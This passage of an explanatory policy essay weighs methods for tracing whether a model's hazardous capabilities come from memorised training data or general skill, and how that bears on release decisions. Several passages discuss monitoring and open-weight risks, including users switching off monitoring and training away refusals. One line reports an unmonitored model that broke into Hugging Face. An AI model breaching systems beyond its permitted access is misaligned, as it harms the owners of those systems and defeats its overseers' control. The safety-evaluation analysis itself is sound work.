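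Other laws require developers to describe their training data. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. The Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has fields for the types of data and their overall size. Developers also name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners.

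Neither law gives an outsider the text needed to search a developer's full corpus. An outsider could download and search the public datasets named in an EU summary, and check whether the listed domains include a website known for hazardous material. A match would mean that the developer had probably collected the material, but the material might not have survived filtering. The outsider could not examine licensed, private or synthetic data, or identify small websites missing from the list. The missing websites are a serious gap if the hazardous details are on specialist pages.

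Confidential review could reveal more than Anthropic's public risk reports, which may leave out training methods. Anthropic promises outside reviewers a version with only legally necessary redactions, and a reviewer could ask the company to search its corpus and explain how it did so. However, Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a report has major redactions and covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company requests one.

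### Reasons to ignore origin

The main argument for defining thresholds by ability alone is that the origin of an ability doesn't change the harm it causes. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the damage is the same whether the model memorized the exploit or devised it.

Attribution is also often wrong, and a rule that let companies use it to discount answers a model had recalled would give them a commercial reason to find recall wherever they looked. An outside evaluator can repeat a capability test on the finished model, but usually cannot check a company's claims about a corpus that only the company can read. The best method, training a second model for comparison, also takes the longest. It could delay a decision about safeguards by months while a model with the dangerous capability already exists.

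These are good reasons not to excuse a model from a threshold because of where its ability came from. But recall still matters when deciding whether the model has the ability at all. If a threshold requires the ability to solve new problems, evaluators need to check for recall to measure that ability correctly.

### Decisions that depend on origin

Once a company knows that a model is dangerous, it has to choose a remedy. Filtering the training data works only if the capability depends on data that the company can identify and is willing to lose. Tracing can help the company find out whether it does before committing to a long training run. Casper and colleagues warn that a company may not discover that a filter is ineffective until the end of training, when it might have to start again.

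The alternatives can also take a lot of compute. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks a model's internal activations for signs of concerning activity, adds about 20 percent to the compute it runs on. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took far less compute but serves a different purpose. It keeps knowledge out of a model, while OpenAI's monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes when a model misbehaves. Filtering also deprives legitimate users of that knowledge.

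The origin of a capability also affects what a company should expect from its next model. If a high score came mostly from leaked answers, the next model may score just as high without being any more dangerous. If the skill grew through general training, it will probably keep growing even if the company removes some hazardous texts. Developers can help others make such forecasts by reporting results like Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without later security data.

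Releasing a model with open weights is riskier because the company cannot take it back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When users found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off external monitoring and train away refusals. It is harder for them to add knowledge the model never learned, so a company considering an open release has more reason to find out whether filtering the training data would remove the capability. It should then test how easily someone could restore the capability with public data.

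Companies often argue that a model adds little to what is already available. Google considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case one more release may add little risk. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its oversight trust when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Capability tests are enough to compare a model with its rivals, but to compare it with public documents, a company has to know whether those documents contain the answers, which corpus search can help determine. Even if a document matches the model's answer perfectly, the model may still add risk if novices could not have found or understood the document alone.

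### Comparing the methods

The table shows what each method can contribute to these decisions. Its error rates and costs each come from a single experiment described earlier, so they are approximate and may not hold in other settings.

| | Corpus search | Membership inference | Influence functions and similar scores | Controlled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The corpus | The model's outputs, preferably with exact probabilities, and similar texts known to be absent from the corpus | The weights and the candidate training texts | The corpus, the training code and the compute to train again |
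| What a positive result shows | A matching text was in the corpus | The text or a near-duplicate was probably in the corpus | The text may have affected the output | The removed texts, as a group, raised the score |
| What a negative result shows | The corpus held no match of the kind the search can detect | Almost nothing | Little, since duplicates and scattered clues can get low scores | The texts did not matter, the filter missed some, other data replaced them, or the task was too hard for both models |
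| Typical error | Matching 13-grams missed 94 to 99.9% of the duplicates of two programming tests | Missed 96% of texts seen once, at a 1% false positive rate | Correlation with retraining of 0.17 for the best method on a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters | Chance differences, since researchers usually train one model per corpus |
| Cost | Two days on one machine to index 1.4 trillion tokens | Low per text, but high if the investigator trains reference models | About $320 for one post-training dataset, but roughly the compute of pretraining for a whole corpus | $476,000 for a set of models with 7 billion parameters |
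| Decisions it can support | Which test items to discount and which texts to consider filtering | Whether to ask the developer for a search | Which texts to remove in a retraining experiment | Whether to filter, and whether to release a filtered model's weights |

Membership inference is the method most accessible to outsiders, but it supports the weakest conclusions. Outsiders who want to influence a threshold decision will therefore usually need the developer's cooperation.

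### A hypothetical release decision

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. It tests the model on 200 questions about hazardous biology, which are open-ended so that guessing doesn't help, and the model answers 124 (62 percent) correctly. Company policy treats a score of 50 percent as a warning that the model may have reached a threshold for either existing or new kinds of weapons. Four teams then investigate where the answers came from.

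The first team searches the corpus and finds exact copies of only 10 questions, but when it searches by meaning, it finds duplicates of 80. The model answered 72 of those 80 correctly and 52 of the other 120 (43 percent). The team concludes that recall pushed the score over the threshold.

An outside auditor who has the weights but not the corpus runs a membership inference attack on the 80 matching pages. The attack flags three of them, and the auditor reports little evidence that the model trained on the 80 pages.

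A third team computes influence scores and finds that textbooks and general research papers rank above the matching pages for most questions. The team therefore believes the model reached the answers by reasoning.

The last team trains two small models, one with all the hazardous material and one without it. The first answers 12 percent of the questions correctly and the second 11 percent, so the team concludes that filtering would achieve nothing.

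Much of this disagreement disappears once the company considers what each method can detect. An attack that catches 3.8 percent of texts seen once should flag about three of 80 pages if all 80 were in the corpus, which matches the auditor's result. The search has already shown that all 80 were there. The influence scores are compatible with reasoning, but also with recall from many duplicates that each received a small share of the credit. The two small models could barely answer any questions, so they had little ability to lose.

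The company still doesn't know whether the model needs the matching pages. It rewrites the 80 questions in two ways and tests the model again:

| Version of the 80 questions | Correct out of 80 | Correct out of the other 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 52 | 62% |
| New wording, same answer | 68 | 52 | 60% |
| Changed problem, so the old answer is wrong | 44 | 52 | 48% |

The 60 percent score is the more relevant one for the threshold on existing kinds of weapons, because the model can use what it has learned even when the wording changes. The company should treat this threshold as possibly reached.

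For new kinds of weapons, 48 percent is the better guide, and it is just below the warning level. However, the company cannot tell whether the model is above or below that level. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and the search may have missed duplicates among the other 120 questions, which would make 48 percent too high.

The company decides not to publish the weights and offers the model through its own service, with monitoring and restrictions on hazardous requests. Before training the next model, it repeats the filtering experiment with models large enough to answer more of the questions. If the filter works on those models, the company can reconsider an open release after testing the filtered model both with relevant documents in the prompt and after fine-tuning.

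Tracing did not overturn the decision here, but it could have with different scores. If the model had answered only 8 of the 80 changed questions, its total would have been 30 percent. The company could then have argued that the model was below the threshold for new weapons. The result for existing weapons would have been the same.

### The cost of being wrong

An investigator can mistake a general skill for recall, or the reverse. If a company dismisses a general skill as recall, it may release a model that can solve problems nobody has published, or delete a few documents and believe it has removed the skill. OpenAI underestimated a model in 2026, though not because of a tracing error. According to Constantin, its chief scientist said this was why the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

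The opposite mistake, taking recall for a general skill, also causes harm. A company that makes it may withhold a model that would have helped security teams repair software or scientists develop vaccines. It may also overestimate what its next model can do, or give up on filtering when deleting a group of documents would have been enough.

A simple calculation shows how certain an investigator must be. Assume that recall alone would be harmless in the case at hand. Let p be the probability that the skill is general, L the cost of releasing a model with a general skill, and C the cost of withholding a model that only recalls. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

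pL < (1 − p)C, or p < C / (C + L).

If a wrongful release would be 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should release the model only if p is below 1/51, or about 2 percent.

Evidence from tracing would rarely be that strong. Suppose a method reports recall for 80 percent of recalled skills and 20 percent of general ones, which is probably generous. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, one report of recall would lower p from 50 to 20 percent. Two independent reports would lower it to about 6 percent, and three to about 1.5 percent. But the methods are not independent. If the corpus contains a copy of the answer that the model doesn't need, a corpus search, a membership attack and an influence score could all mistakenly indicate recall because of that copy.

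The required certainty is lower for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. If a wrongful release is only three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the cutoff for p is 25 percent, and one report of recall would be enough. The same evidence could therefore justify offering a model as a monitored service but not publishing its weights.
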